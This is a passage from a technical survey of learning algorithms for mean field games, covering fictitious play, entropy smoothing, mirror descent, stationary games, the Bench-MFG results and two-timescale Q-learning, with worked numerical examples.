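Here |A| is the number of actions, K_Q bounds how fast Q changes with the population, K_M bounds how fast the flow changes with the policy, and q_max and q_min are the largest and smallest probabilities in q. They also prove that as the temperature τ tends to zero, the regularised equilibria become approximate equilibria of the original game with many players. A temperature high enough for convergence may therefore be too high for an accurate approximation.

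### The cost of smoothing in the two-location game

In the two-location game, A pays 1.4 − 2m more than B when a share m is at A. With a uniform reference policy, the softmax response puts a share

B_τ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.4 − 2m)/τ))

at A. Its slope is never steeper than 1/(2τ), so plain repetition is a contraction whenever τ exceeds 0.5. At τ = 1, starting from m = 1, the next shares are 0.354, 0.666, 0.517, 0.591 and 0.555, approaching 0.566 instead of 0.7. The table shows the effect at other temperatures.

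| Temperature τ | Regularised equilibrium (share at A) | Exploitability in the original game | Steepest slope | Plain repetition from m = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.116 | 0.5 | Converges |
| 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.090 | 0.83 | Converges |
| 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.023 | 5 | Alternates between about 0.002 and 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.003 | 50 | Alternates between about 0 and 1 |

The bias is roughly 0.42τ when τ is small. It pulls the population towards an even split, because entropy rewards players for randomising even when one location is better.

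Cui and Koeppl study the same game without the bonus at A. Their general formula guarantees convergence for τ above 1, and they observed convergence from 0.7 upwards. The slope calculation gives a threshold of 0.5 here too, so the general bound is conservative.

If players prefer to be together, smoothing can remove the better equilibria. With rewards m at A and 1 − m at B, the original game has equilibria at m = 0, ½ and 1. Above temperature τ = 0.5, the smoothed map is a contraction, so it has only one fixed point. That point is the even split, where each player earns ½ instead of the 1 they would earn if they all chose A or all chose B.

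### Softmax fictitious play

We can also combine smoothing with averaging. Guo and Laurière describe softmax fictitious play, which replaces the best response to the average flow with a softmax response and leaves the averaging step as it is. This allows lower temperatures than plain repetition does. At τ = 0.1 in the two-location game, the average converges to 0.666 under the classical schedule.

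With smoothing, the iteration can also converge with a constant learning rate. For a rate λ, the update is (1 − λ)m + λB_τ(m), and Guo and Laurière's analysis of a one-step congestion game shows that it is a contraction if λ < 2/(1 + 1/(2τ)) for rewards like ours. This bound is 1/3 at τ = 0.1 and 0.039 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1, a rate of 0.1 cuts the share's distance from 0.666 by more than half per iteration near the end, whereas the same rate left the share cycling without smoothing. In the game where players like company, a small rate does not help the iteration reach the even split if τ is below 0.5. The softmax response is then further from the split than the forecast was, so even a small step toward that response moves away from the split.

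In this example, the bias from smoothing outweighs its benefit if we want an accurate answer. Ordinary fictitious play is within 0.7/k of the true equilibrium at iteration k, so from iteration 21 onwards it is closer than the limit of the smoothed version at τ = 0.1.

The evidence for smoothing is more favourable in games that the earlier theorems do not cover. Cui and Koeppl tested an epidemic model in which the infected share affects each player's chance of infection. Fictitious play alone did not converge to an equilibrium, and adding entropy gave better results. They also reported a failure in a rock-paper-scissors game, but their implementation averaged the action probabilities without visit weights and then averaged the resulting flows again. When they averaged only the policies, fictitious play found the exact equilibrium of that game but still failed in the epidemic model.

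### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent also uses a softmax, but it adds up values across iterations where fictitious play averages distributions. Each iteration computes the flow produced by the current policy πᵏ, then the values Qᵏ of that policy against this flow. Qᵏₜ(x, a) is the expected reward from taking action a now and following πᵏ afterwards, so no best response is needed. The update is

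Yᵏ⁺¹ₜ(x, a) = Yᵏₜ(x, a) + η Qᵏₜ(x, a),

πᵏ⁺¹ₜ(a | x) = exp(Yᵏ⁺¹ₜ(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(Yᵏ⁺¹ₜ(x, b)),

with step size η and Y⁰ = 0. Although the policy is a softmax, it has no permanent bias towards randomness. If one action keeps earning more than another, the difference between their sums grows without limit and the worse action disappears.

In the two-location game with η = 1, each iteration adds 1.4 − 2m to the logarithm of the odds m/(1 − m), where m is the share of the population at A. Starting from an even split, m takes the values 0.5, 0.599, 0.646, 0.670 and 0.683. The updates stop only at m = 0.7, where both locations give the same reward, and near that point each iteration reduces the error by about 42%. The method uses the last policy as its answer, which avoids the difficulty of averaging neural networks.

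*Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* proves that the continuous-time version converges to the unique equilibrium of any strictly monotone game in which the crowd does not affect movement. The proof follows a distance H between the current policy π and the equilibrium policy π*. For the softmax, H is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, summed over places and times with the equilibrium population as weights. The two terms in the paper's formula for its rate of change combine into

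dH/ds = −[J(π*; M(π)) − J(π; M(π))].

The bracketed term is what one player would gain by switching to the equilibrium policy while everyone else keeps the current one. Strict monotonicity makes this gain positive away from equilibrium. In the two-location game, it equals 2(m − 0.7)².

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the game must be strictly monotone. The equilibrium policy earns zero against every population, and the population's own policy also earns zero against it. H therefore never changes, and the continuous-time policy circles the equilibrium forever unless it starts there. With finite steps, the policy moves away from the equilibrium, because exponential weights make H rise whenever the three values differ. Fictitious play does converge in this game. The theorem for mirror descent gives no rate, and Guo and Laurière note that the discrete algorithm needs a separate analysis with conditions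 on the step size. In the 2021 paper's experiments, mirror descent nevertheless converged much faster than fictitious play.

### Convergence of the last policy, with less bias

Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, which later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, add regularisation to mirror descent. With a reference policy σ that gives every action positive probability, their update is

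πᵏ⁺¹(a | x) ∝ σ(a | x)^(ητ) · πᵏ(a | x)^(1 − ητ) · exp(η Qᵏ(x, a)),

where Q now includes the penalty for departing from σ at later steps. The first factor pulls the policy back towards σ, which counteracts the outward drift seen in rock-paper-scissors. If η is small enough, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ητ/2 per iteration. The theorem requires monotonicity but not strict monotonicity, and covers the last policy instead of an average. Earlier bounds for monotone regularised games had needed on the order of 1/ε or 1/ε² iterations to reach accuracy ε, and this one needs on the order of log(1/ε).

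The limit is still biased by an amount of order τ. To remove the bias without lowering the temperature, Isobe and colleagues solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. In the two-location game with τ = 1 and a uniform first reference, the successive solutions are 0.566, 0.610, 0.639 and 0.658, and continue towards 0.7. Cui and Koeppl had tried the same idea, which they called prior descent. In the epidemic model it lowered exploitability to about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best temperature with a fixed uniform reference.

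Isobe and colleagues state a theorem that these repeated solutions converge to the set of equilibria in every monotone game, but they give no rate. Their 2024 proof sketch measures progress by how much reward each new policy loses against the equilibrium population. In the two-location game this loss is always zero, because both locations give a reward of −0.3 at equilibrium. The solutions still converge there, but their progress comes from the divergence between successive policies, a term the sketch discards, so the sketch doesn't cover this game. The practical algorithm, which solves each regularised game only approximately, reduced exploitability steadily on the ring-shaped beach, but its convergence rate remains a conjecture.

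Two papers extend this line of work. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) studies mirror-prox, a method that takes a trial step, evaluates the game there, and uses the result to update the original point. Its convergence analysis also assumes monotonicity but not strict monotonicity. *Bregman-projected mirror methods for regularized stationary mean-field games* (2026) proves convergence at a fixed regularisation strength for stationary games in continuous space. Subsequences of the regularised solutions also converge as the strength tends to zero.

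### Games of deciding when to stop

Jumps are especially severe when a player's only decision is when to stop, such as when to sell an asset. At each moment a player either continues or leaves permanently, and a small change in the forecast can make a large part of the population leave at once.

Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, let players randomise their stopping times. A player's strategy specifies the probability of having stopped by each time t, and this probability never falls as t increases. An entropy term makes the objective strictly concave in the strategy, so a gradual exit can be better than stopping with certainty at one moment. Players respond to the distribution of those still in the game and to when and where others stopped. These affect players' rewards but not how their states move.

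Dianetti and colleagues prove that fictitious play converges in the regularised game over a finite horizon under either Lasry-Lions monotonicity or supermodularity. Supermodularity means roughly that staying longer becomes more attractive when others stay longer. The supermodular result is useful because it covers games that reward players for acting alike, which monotone games discourage.

Both results hold at a fixed temperature, so the limit is an equilibrium of the regularised game. As the temperature falls to zero, subsequences of these equilibria converge to equilibria of the original stopping game, and under monotonicity the whole family converges. Dianetti and colleagues leave numerical tests to a companion paper.

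*Mean Field Competition of Optimal Switching* (2026) applies a similar algorithm to players who can switch repeatedly between several modes. Players choose their first mode by a softmax, and their switching rates then depend exponentially on the values of the modes divided by the temperature. At iteration n, the new response enters the population average with weight 1/(n + 1).

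## Infinite horizon with a stationary population

In a stationary game, fictitious play updates a single distribution μ̄ instead of a whole flow. The finite-horizon convergence proof carries over to some versions of the stationary game, but in another common version the average can cycle forever, even if the game is monotone.

### One policy and one distribution

An iteration again starts with a best response to μ̄. Instead of using backward induction, we start from any guess for Q and repeatedly apply

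Q(x, a) ← r(x, a, μ̄) + γ Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, a) · max over b of Q(x′, b).

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 100 sweeps reduce the error to less than 0.003% of its original size, and the same reduction takes about ten times as many sweeps with γ = 0.99.

Next, we need the policy's long-run distribution, which solves μ = Φ(μ, π). We can solve this as a system of linear equations, or apply the policy to any starting distribution until the shares stop changing. On the seven-place beach, for example, suppose everybody's policy is to walk to the bar and stay there. Anyone within one place of the bar is at place 3 + e at the next step, where e is the random push. In the long run, a share ζ of the population is therefore at the bar and (1 − ζ)/2 is on each side.

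Finally, we average this distribution into μ̄ with weight λₖ. The averaged policy weights each past policy by its long-run share at each place.

All of this assumes that each policy has only one long-run distribution. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the transition probabilities change gradually with the population, but a policy can have several. For example, suppose everybody to the left of the bar steps left and everybody to the right steps right. A push can cancel a step but not reverse it, so nobody returns to the middle. The population ends up at the two ends of the beach, in proportions that depend on where people started. Magnino and colleagues assume a unique long-run distribution for every policy, which strictly speaking rules out their own beach game. This causes no problem as long as the algorithm never uses a policy with several long-run distributions.

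The long-run distribution is unique if players can get from any place to any other under the policy. A small probability of being moved to a random place, whatever the player does, also guarantees uniqueness. If the crowd affects movement, the equation for μ is nonlinear because the transition probabilities also depend on μ.

### Three definitions of the stationary game

The stationary version introduced at the start combines discounted rewards with an invariant population, one whose distribution stays constant under the policy. A player who considers deviating starts in a state drawn from μ, like a randomly chosen member of the population.

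In the average-reward, or ergodic, version, players maximise their average reward per time step over an infinite horizon. There is no discount factor, and rewards from any finite period do not affect the average. Laurière and colleagues expect the discounted equilibrium to approach the average-reward one as γ tends to 1. The average-reward version also describes long finite games. Bai, Laurière and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-fictitious-play for Potential Monotone Ergodic Mean-field Games* that optimal behaviour over a long horizon often stays close to a steady state for most of the time, with an adjustment at each end.

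The third version uses the discounted distribution (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ μₜ, where μ₀ is a given distribution m₀. Laurière and colleagues interpret it as the distribution of the final location of a player who stops for good with probability 1 − γ at each step. It is also the steady-state distribution of visitors on a beach where a share 1 − γ of them leaves at each step and newcomers with distribution m₀ replace them.

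In this last version, we let a deviating player start from m₀, like any newcomer. Laurière and colleagues instead reuse the reward from the first version, in which the player starts from μ. The choice affects exploitability, and therefore the proof, but not the algorithm, because a policy that is optimal from every place is optimal for any starting distribution.

### Which versions inherit the proof

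The finite-horizon proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by the same population shares that fictitious play averages.

This also holds for average rewards. If ρ(x, a) = μ(x) π(a | x) is the long-run share of players who are at x and take action a, the average reward is Σ ρ(x, a) r(x, a, μ̄). The shares only have to satisfy the linear equations

Σₐ ρ(x′, a) = Σₓ Σₐ ρ(x, a) p(x′ | x, a),

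so averaging the shares of several policies again gives the shares of a policy. The earlier calculation then works without the sum over time steps. In continuous learning time s, exploitability is at most E(1)/s if the game is monotone, the crowd does not affect movement, and long-run distributions are unique. The Frank-Wolfe bounds for concave potentials carry over for the same reason. The discrete-time argument of Hadikhanloo and Silva should carry over too, since it uses the same linearity, but it still needs unique best responses.

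According to Bai and colleagues, Mouzouni showed earlier that in average-reward games in continuous space, the population converges to equilibrium if it starts close enough and everybody keeps best-responding to its current distribution. The next section covers Bai and colleagues' own theorem, which is about a player who learns from a single trajectory.

The discounted-distribution version also passes the test. Its shares satisfy

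Σₐ ρ(x′, a) = (1 − γ) m₀(x′) + γ Σₓ Σₐ ρ(x, a) p(x′ | x, a),

which is again linear, and a newcomer's total reward is Σ ρ(x, a) r(x, a, μ̄)/(1 − γ).

Perrin and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem in an appendix. They assume finitely many states and actions, a separable monotone reward, and transition probabilities that do not depend on the crowd. Instead of the normalised distribution, they use the expected discounted number of visits to each place,

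ν_π(x′) = m₀(x′) + γ Σₓ Σₐ ν_π(x) π(a | x) p(x′ | x, a),

which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The average ν̄ follows dν̄/ds = (ν_BR − ν̄)/s for s ≥ 1, where ν_BR belongs to a best response to ν̄. The theorem states that the exploitability of the policy that generates ν̄ satisfies dE/ds ≤ −E/s, so that E(s) ≤ E(1)/s. Both the population and the deviating player start from m₀.

Perrin and colleagues also ran the discrete algorithm on the ring-shaped beach with γ = 0.9. Exploitability fell like 1/k with exact best responses and more slowly with Q-learning, and both methods reached the same distribution. They plotted the population after 300 time steps, when it had almost stopped changing, whereas the theorem concerns the discounted average over all time steps.

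The version with discounted rewards and an invariant population fails the test. Let β be the long-run distribution of the best response to μ̄, and let d be the discounted distribution of one player who starts from μ̄ and uses that response. The player's earnings depend on d, but fictitious play moves the average towards β. Repeating the calculation gives

dE/ds = −E/s + (1/(1 − γ)) Σₓ (d(x) − μ̄(x)) ġ(x),

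where ġ(x) is the rate at which the crowd's contribution to the reward at x changes. In the finite-horizon proof, the bracket contained β − μ̄, and monotonicity ensured that the sum was not positive. But d includes the places that the player passes through before settling down, and monotonicity does not determine the sign of the new sum.

The proof still works with two places, because d − μ̄ is then never a negative multiple of β − μ̄. It also works if a player can reach any place in one step from anywhere and the best response sends everybody to the same place, because then d − μ̄ = γ(β − μ̄). It can fail when reaching a place takes more than one step.

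### A monotone game in which the average keeps cycling

We modify the population version of rock-paper-scissors so that, at each time step, a player can only stay or move one step along the cycle rock → scissors → paper → rock. To get from scissors to rock, a player therefore has to pass through paper, which loses to scissors. We also add a tiny chance of being moved to a random choice, so that long-run distributions are unique, and ignore its effect on the numbers below. The game is monotone, and in equilibrium a third of the players are at each choice.

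Suppose scissors have become so common that rock earns as much as scissors and will soon earn more. With average rewards, players at scissors would leave for rock as soon as it earned more, because the single loss at paper on the way does not count. With discounted rewards, they wait until rock's advantage makes up for that loss. Meanwhile, the average keeps moving and overshoots.

We can calculate the effect exactly in continuous learning time. If the two best choices both earn a at the moment when one overtakes the other, then at the next such moment the two best choices earn

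a′ = (2 − γ)a / (1 + 3(2 − γ)a).

For small a, this is about (2 − γ)a, which is larger than a, so the population moves away from the equilibrium. The cycle settles where a = (1 − γ)/(3(2 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9, this value is about 0.03, and the share of players at each choice swings between about 0.30 and 0.36. If everybody starts at rock, exploitability falls from 7.2 but levels off at about 0.27 instead of reaching zero. With γ = 0.5, the shares swing between 0.22 and 0.44. As γ approaches 1, the cycle shrinks to the equilibrium, which agrees with the convergence proof for average rewards.

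Monotonicity and exact best responses therefore do not guarantee convergence in this version. A contraction still guarantees it, because it compares whole distributions and does not depend on how we measure a deviating player's earnings. The contraction results of Anahtarci and colleagues cover both discounted and average costs.

### The test games in Bench-MFG

*Bench-MFG*, a collection of test problems by Magnino and colleagues, covers seven classes of games with discounted rewards and a stationary population. Its results are therefore useful evidence about the version for which the proof fails. The main experiments compute best responses from the known rules of each game.

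| Class | Test game | Effect of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Seven places in a row, with higher rewards further along | None |
| Contractive | Two places with a high cost of switching | Too weak to change anyone's choice |
| Monotone | Beach with one bar | Makes a place less attractive |
| Several equilibria | Beach with two bars | Makes a place more attractive |
| Potential | Four connected rooms on an 11 × 11 grid | Makes a place less attractive |
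| Cyclic | Rock-paper-scissors | Rewards choices that beat the common ones |
| Crowd-dependent movement | Epidemic; crowded 5 × 5 grid | Raises the risk of infection; blocks movement |

On the crowded grid, players want to reach one corner, but their chance of entering a place falls as it fills up and is zero once it reaches a fixed capacity. Magnino and colleagues show an equilibrium in which no player moves.

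For each test game, all algorithms started from the same random policies. The reported results use the settings with the lowest final exploitability, averaged over four random seeds. Classical fictitious play and repeated best response have no settings to tune, averaging with a constant learning rate has one, and online mirror descent has two. Choosing settings by the same score used to compare the algorithms favours those with more settings to tune.

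Another difference is that fictitious play returns the averaged policy, while the constant-rate version returns the latest best response, which never mixes actions. If the constant-rate version does badly in a game that requires a mixed policy, this difference may be the reason, rather than the learning rate.

Magnino and colleagues report that fictitious play was robust and converged even in games that are not monotone, where no theorem guarantees convergence. Mirror descent often reached low exploitability in the games in the table, particularly the cyclic one, but was very sensitive to its settings. Its success in the cyclic game is surprising because it circles the equilibrium in the simplest form of rock-paper-scissors. Choosing the best settings after the runs may have helped, since very small steps can keep the policy close to a good starting point.

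### Two bars and many equilibria

In the two-bar game, the bars are at places 2 and 4 of the seven-place beach, and the reward is

r(x, a, μ) = −c₁|a| − c₂ · min(|x − 2|, |x − 4|) + α μ(x).

With c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 15 and α = 60, mirror descent gathered the population at one bar, while particle swarm optimisation, which searches directly for policies with low exploitability, gathered it at the other.

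Magnino and colleagues count only these two equilibria, but their formula allows more. If there are no random pushes and everybody is at place 3, between the bars, each person earns 60 − 15 = 45. An empty bar offers 0, so nobody wants to leave. The same is true at the ends of the beach, where each person in a crowd earns 60 − 30 = 30. Each of the seven places can therefore hold the whole population in equilibrium. Exploitability is zero in every case, although the rewards differ by up to a factor of two, so Magnino and colleagues are right to recommend showing the equilibrium as well as its exploitability.

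### Random games

Hand-built games may happen to suit one algorithm, so Magnino and colleagues also generate random ones, which they call MF-Garnets. Each game has random base rewards and transition probabilities, which are then modified according to the population distribution. An additive effect adds a random linear function of that distribution to the base values, and a multiplicative effect multiplies them by such a function. The monotone theorems do not apply because the population affects transitions in all of these games.

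The table shows the mean ± standard deviation of the final exploitability for four families of ten games each. The games have either 5 states and 5 actions or 25 states and 10 actions.

| Algorithm | 5 states, additive movement, multiplicative rewards | 5 states, both multiplicative | 25 states, both additive | 25 states, multiplicative movement, additive rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain repetition | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
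| Constant learning rate | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.040 ± 0.119 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |

Fictitious play has the lowest mean of the four in both families of small games, but this ranking depends on only a few games and could easily change in another sample of ten. When both effects are multiplicative, the standard deviation for plain repetition is three times the mean, which is the largest ratio possible for ten non-negative numbers and occurs only if nine of them are zero. Plain repetition therefore practically solved nine games and failed on one, with an exploitability of about 0.73. The same is true of the constant-rate version, which had an exploitability of about 0.40 in the game it failed on. For fictitious play in the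 first column, the mean and standard deviation imply that a single game contributed at least 80% of the total exploitability.

In the 25-state games, even plain repetition reaches a mean of about 0.001 or less, so most of them do not need averaging. The crowd effects are probably weak because they are sums of many random terms, which tend to cancel when the population is spread out. Plain repetition has found the equilibrium once the best response stops changing. Fictitious play approaches it only gradually because its average still includes early responses, which may be why it is slightly worse here. Mirror descent is far worse than the other three in both families.

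Magnino and colleagues then increased the number of states from 10 to 400, with six actions and five random seeds. At 400 states, plain repetition, the constant-rate version and fictitious play all kept mean exploitability below 0.001 with multiplicative movement and additive rewards, and below 0.02 with additive movement and multiplicative rewards. Particle swarm optimisation ended above 5 in both cases.

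On one graphics processor, fictitious play took 274 and 277 seconds, particle swarm optimisation took more than 420, and the other methods took 173–181. Fictitious play may be slower than most of the other methods because it maintains an averaged policy. These runs show that exact best responses are practical with 400 states, but they are not evidence that averaging helps in large games, because plain repetition does equally well.

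### Searching over a few numbers instead

In many economic models, players react only to a summary of the population, such as total production or the fraction of drivers who are free. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2026) uses this to find equilibria without requiring monotonicity, a potential or a contraction.

Suppose the summary is a single number m between two known bounds. For a candidate m, we compute the softmax policy that is optimal with an entropy bonus of weight τ, then its long-run distribution, and then the value F(m) that this distribution implies. An equilibrium of the regularised game is a value of m for which F(m) = m.

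Light finds a solution of F(m) = m by bisection, testing the midpoint m of the interval. If F(m) is below m, the search continues in the lower half. Otherwise it continues in the upper half. The values of F stay in the original interval, so F(m) is at least m at the lower end and at most m at the upper end. Each test keeps this true of the remaining half, which therefore contains a solution if F is continuous. Ten tests shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length, and Light's inventory example typically needed 10 to 15.

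The theorem assumes finitely many states, rewards and transitions that vary continuously, and a unique long-run distribution for every candidate m. Light shows that the entropy bonus is unnecessary if the optimal policy is already unique and continuous in m. Otherwise, with the bonus, a player could gain at most τ log(A)/(1 − γ) by deviating in the original game, where A is the largest number of available actions. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 0.11.

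Light's simplest example has two states and no choices. A player's probability of being in state 1 at the next step equals the current share of players in state 2. If 0.8 of the players start in state 1, that share alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Bisection finds the equilibrium of 0.5 at its first test. Similar cycles occur in standard models of competing firms. Light notes that a constant learning rate does not solve the problem in general, because a steeper response can still make the updates overshoot.

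Averaging with shrinking steps works when the unknown is a single number. If m is a population average and we compute each long-run distribution with m held fixed, softmax fictitious play follows dm/ds = (F(m) − m)/s in continuous time. The direction in which m moves depends only on m, so m cannot return to a value it has left and must settle at a solution. The main advantage of bisection is therefore speed, since each test halves the remaining interval.

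Bisection can also find equilibria that a learning population would avoid. In the earlier game where players like company, bisection tests the even split first and stops there because it is an equilibrium, though a poor one. Softmax fictitious play moves away from it at a low temperature.

With several numbers, a single comparison no longer shows which part of the range to discard, and averages can cycle. Light therefore divides the range into small simplices (triangles in two dimensions), estimates F at their corners, and interpolates linearly between them to get a continuous approximation of F. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this approximation maps at least one point to itself. The algorithm finds a simplex containing such a point, improves the estimates at its corners, and repeats. Light proves that if the grid is fine enough, the result eventually stays as close as desired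 to the set of regularised equilibria, even when there are several.

Light uses this method for an economy with two groups of households, where wages and interest rates depend on the average wealth of each group. If we divide the range of each average into 20 parts, the grid has 441 corners and 800 triangles. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of summary values. On the seven-place beach, players react to the share of people at every place. Six of these shares are independent, so the same spacing would need about 86 million corners.

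## Updating policy and population at the same time

In a stationary game, fictitious play solves a complete control problem every time it updates the population average. Early in a run, much of this work is wasted, because the population estimate is still far from equilibrium and the next iteration will change it. Single-loop methods avoid this waste by alternating small policy improvements with small updates to the population estimate.

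### One small step for each

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games*, analyse a single-loop method for discounted games with an entropy bonus of weight τ. Given a policy πᵏ and a population estimate μᵏ, an iteration begins by estimating the values Qᵏ of πᵏ against μᵏ. The policy then changes to

πᵏ⁺¹(a | x) ∝ πᵏ(a | x)^(1 − ητ) · exp(η Qᵏ(x, a)),

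where η is the policy's learning rate. This is the mirror-descent update of Isobe and colleagues with a uniform reference policy. Xie and colleagues also mix in a small share of uniformly random actions, which keeps every probability above zero. The population estimate follows with its own learning rate λ:

μᵏ⁺¹ = (1 − λ) μᵏ + λ Φ(μᵏ, πᵏ⁺¹).

Φ moves the population by a single time step, so the algorithm never computes a long-run distribution either. Xie and colleagues regard the method as fictitious play because the policy responds to the whole history. Apart from the random actions, the policy is a softmax of a weighted sum of all past Q values.

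Their convergence theorem assumes a contraction, c₁c₂ + c₃ < 1. As in Cui and Koeppl's condition, c₁ limits how strongly the regularised best response reacts to the population, and c₂ limits how strongly the next distribution reacts to the policy. The constant c₃ limits how strongly the next distribution depends on the current one when the policy stays the same. The theorem also assumes that best responses to different populations lead agents to similar states, and that the states visited change at most in proportion to changes in the population.

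The condition on c₃ is hard to satisfy even on its own. On the seven-place beach, one population might be spread evenly over places 1, 2 and 3, and another over places 4, 5 and 6. If a policy gathers the first at place 2 and the second at place 5, the two distributions are at least as far apart in Euclidean distance after one step as they were before. So c₃ is at least 1, however weak the crowd effect is.

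### Choosing the two learning rates

For a run of K iterations, Xie and colleagues set η proportional to K^(−2/5) and λ proportional to K^(−4/5). They prove that the average distance from the regularised equilibrium is then at most a constant times

(√(log K) · K^(−1/5) + √ε) / √τ,

where ε is the error in estimating Q. The bound holds for both the policy and the population.

These exponents come from balancing several errors. The policy chases a moving target, the best response to the current population estimate. Each iteration closes a fraction ητ of the gap, but the population's movement, which is of order λ, shifts the target. Leaving out ε, logarithms and constants, the average policy error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most

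1/(ηK) + λ/η + η.

The three terms come from the starting policy, the moving target and the finite policy steps. The average population error is at most

1/(λK) + √(policy error),

with a square root because the distance between two policies is at most of the order of the square root of their divergence. Setting λ = η² makes the target's movement as costly as the finite policy steps. The population error is then about 1/(η²K) + √η, and the two terms are equal when η = K^(−2/5). Both are then K^(−1/5).

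If the constants are 1, a run of 100,000 iterations uses η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, so the population moves a hundred times more slowly than the policy. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many iterations. If the bound described typical behaviour, this increase would cancel any saving from doing less computation per iteration. Under a weaker assumption about which places best responses visit, the rate slows to K^(−1/9). Xie and colleagues leave open whether learning rates that vary during the run would do better.

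The contraction condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-location game at τ = 0.1, it fails because the softmax response has a slope of up to 5. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the odds that the policy chooses A, and let p be the corresponding probability. For small steps, the two updates follow

dm/ds = λ(p − m), dℓ/ds = η(1.4 − 2m − τℓ).

Under these equations, m converges to the regularised equilibrium, m ≈ 0.666, for any positive λ and η. If λ is less than about η/200, m approaches this value without oscillating in the final stage. If the two rates are similar, m oscillates around it with shrinking swings, because the policy still reflects an earlier population.

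Moving the population one step at a time can also prevent cycles. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game from the previous section, players had to pass through paper to get from scissors to rock, and averaging long-run distributions made the population cycle. With γ = 0.9 and softmax responses, a linear approximation near equilibrium gives the same instability at temperatures below about 0.03. If the population estimate moves by Φ, and slowly compared with the policy, the approximation gives shrinking cycles at every temperature. The estimate then passes through paper as the players do, instead of jumping towards a distribution they would reach only later.

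### Q-learning at two speeds

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, go further and learn from the experience of one player, who doesn't know the rules and can't observe the population. In the simplest form of the method, the player takes action A at place X, receives a reward R and lands at X′. The updates are

Q(X, A) ← Q(X, A) + ρ_Q · [R + γ · max over b of Q(X′, b) − Q(X, A)],

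μ ← μ + ρ_μ · [δ(X′) − μ],

where δ(X′) puts all the weight on X′. The environment calculates rewards and movements as if μ were the true population.

If ρ_μ/ρ_Q tends to zero, the population looks almost constant to the Q update. Q therefore has time to approach the optimal values against μ, and the population slowly follows

dμ/ds = Φ(μ, π_μ) − μ,

where π_μ is a best response to μ. This movement stops only when μ is invariant under its own best response, which makes it a stationary equilibrium.

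If ρ_Q/ρ_μ tends to zero, the population adjusts to each new policy almost at once. Angiuli and colleagues argue that the algorithm then finds the cooperative optimum, the policy a planner would choose for everybody. Finding this policy is the mean-field control problem.

Both cases also require each learning rate to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, so that random errors eventually average out. Rates of the form 1/(1 + n)^ω meet both conditions when ½ < ω ≤ 1. For the game, Angiuli and colleagues used ω = 0.55 for Q and 0.85 for the population. After 10,000 updates, these rates are 0.0063 and 0.0004. For the cooperative problem they used 0.65 for Q and 0.15 for the population, but 0.15 is too small to meet the condition on squares. The population estimate stayed noisy, so they averaged it over the last 10,000 of 80,000 episodes.

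The test problem was linear-quadratic, and each player's objective included a penalty of five times the square of the population's mean position. An individual ignores this penalty because they cannot change the mean, but a planner takes it into account. The mean is about 0.8 at the game equilibrium and about 0.1 at the cooperative optimum, and the algorithm approached one or the other depending on the exponents.

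### Why the cooperative case needs more than speed

With exact updates, Q and μ both stop changing only when Q is optimal against μ and μ is invariant under the resulting policy. These conditions don't depend on the learning rates, so an algorithm with one population estimate can settle only at an equilibrium of the game, or a smoothed version of one, however fast it updates that estimate.

A planner has to ask what would happen if everybody at x took action a. So Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues use a separate distribution for every combination of place and action in the cooperative case of their later convergence proof, *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023). A separate simulated player generates each distribution by always taking a at x and following the current policy elsewhere. The seven-place beach would need 21 such players.

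The example has two places, 0 and 1. Players can stay or move, and an action has the opposite effect 1% of the time. At each step, every player incurs a cost of five times the share of players at place 0, and players at place 1 incur an additional cost of 1. In equilibrium, everybody tries to be at place 0, and the average cost per step is 4.96. A planner would send everybody to place 1, for an average cost of 1.04. The sampled algorithms found both solutions, with 99% of the population at place 0 in the game and 1% in the cooperative problem.

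This is a useful check of the cooperative algorithm but a weak test of the learning rates. The crowd's cost is the same at both places, so an individual's best policy does not depend on the population. With exact, simultaneous updates and a single population estimate, players would learn to go to place 0 whatever the two learning rates were. The cooperative result here comes from the separate distributions.

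It is less clear why the 2020 experiment approached the cooperative optimum with a single distribution for each time step of an episode. One possible reason is that the population's learning rate was still about 0.18 after 80,000 episodes. The player's own position then made up about 18% of the crowd estimate used to calculate the cost, so the player had some influence over that estimate. In *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, An, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a more general analysis, using a Lyapunov function built from the errors in both Q and the population to prove convergence at a known speed for every fixed ratio of the rates.

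### What the 2023 proof assumes

Angiuli and colleagues use Vivek Borkar's theory of stochastic approximation at two timescales. They first prove convergence for exact updates of all values at once, then for updates from random samples, and finally for the realistic case where each step updates only the value of the action just taken. The last case also requires the player to try every action at every place with a frequency that does not fall to zero.

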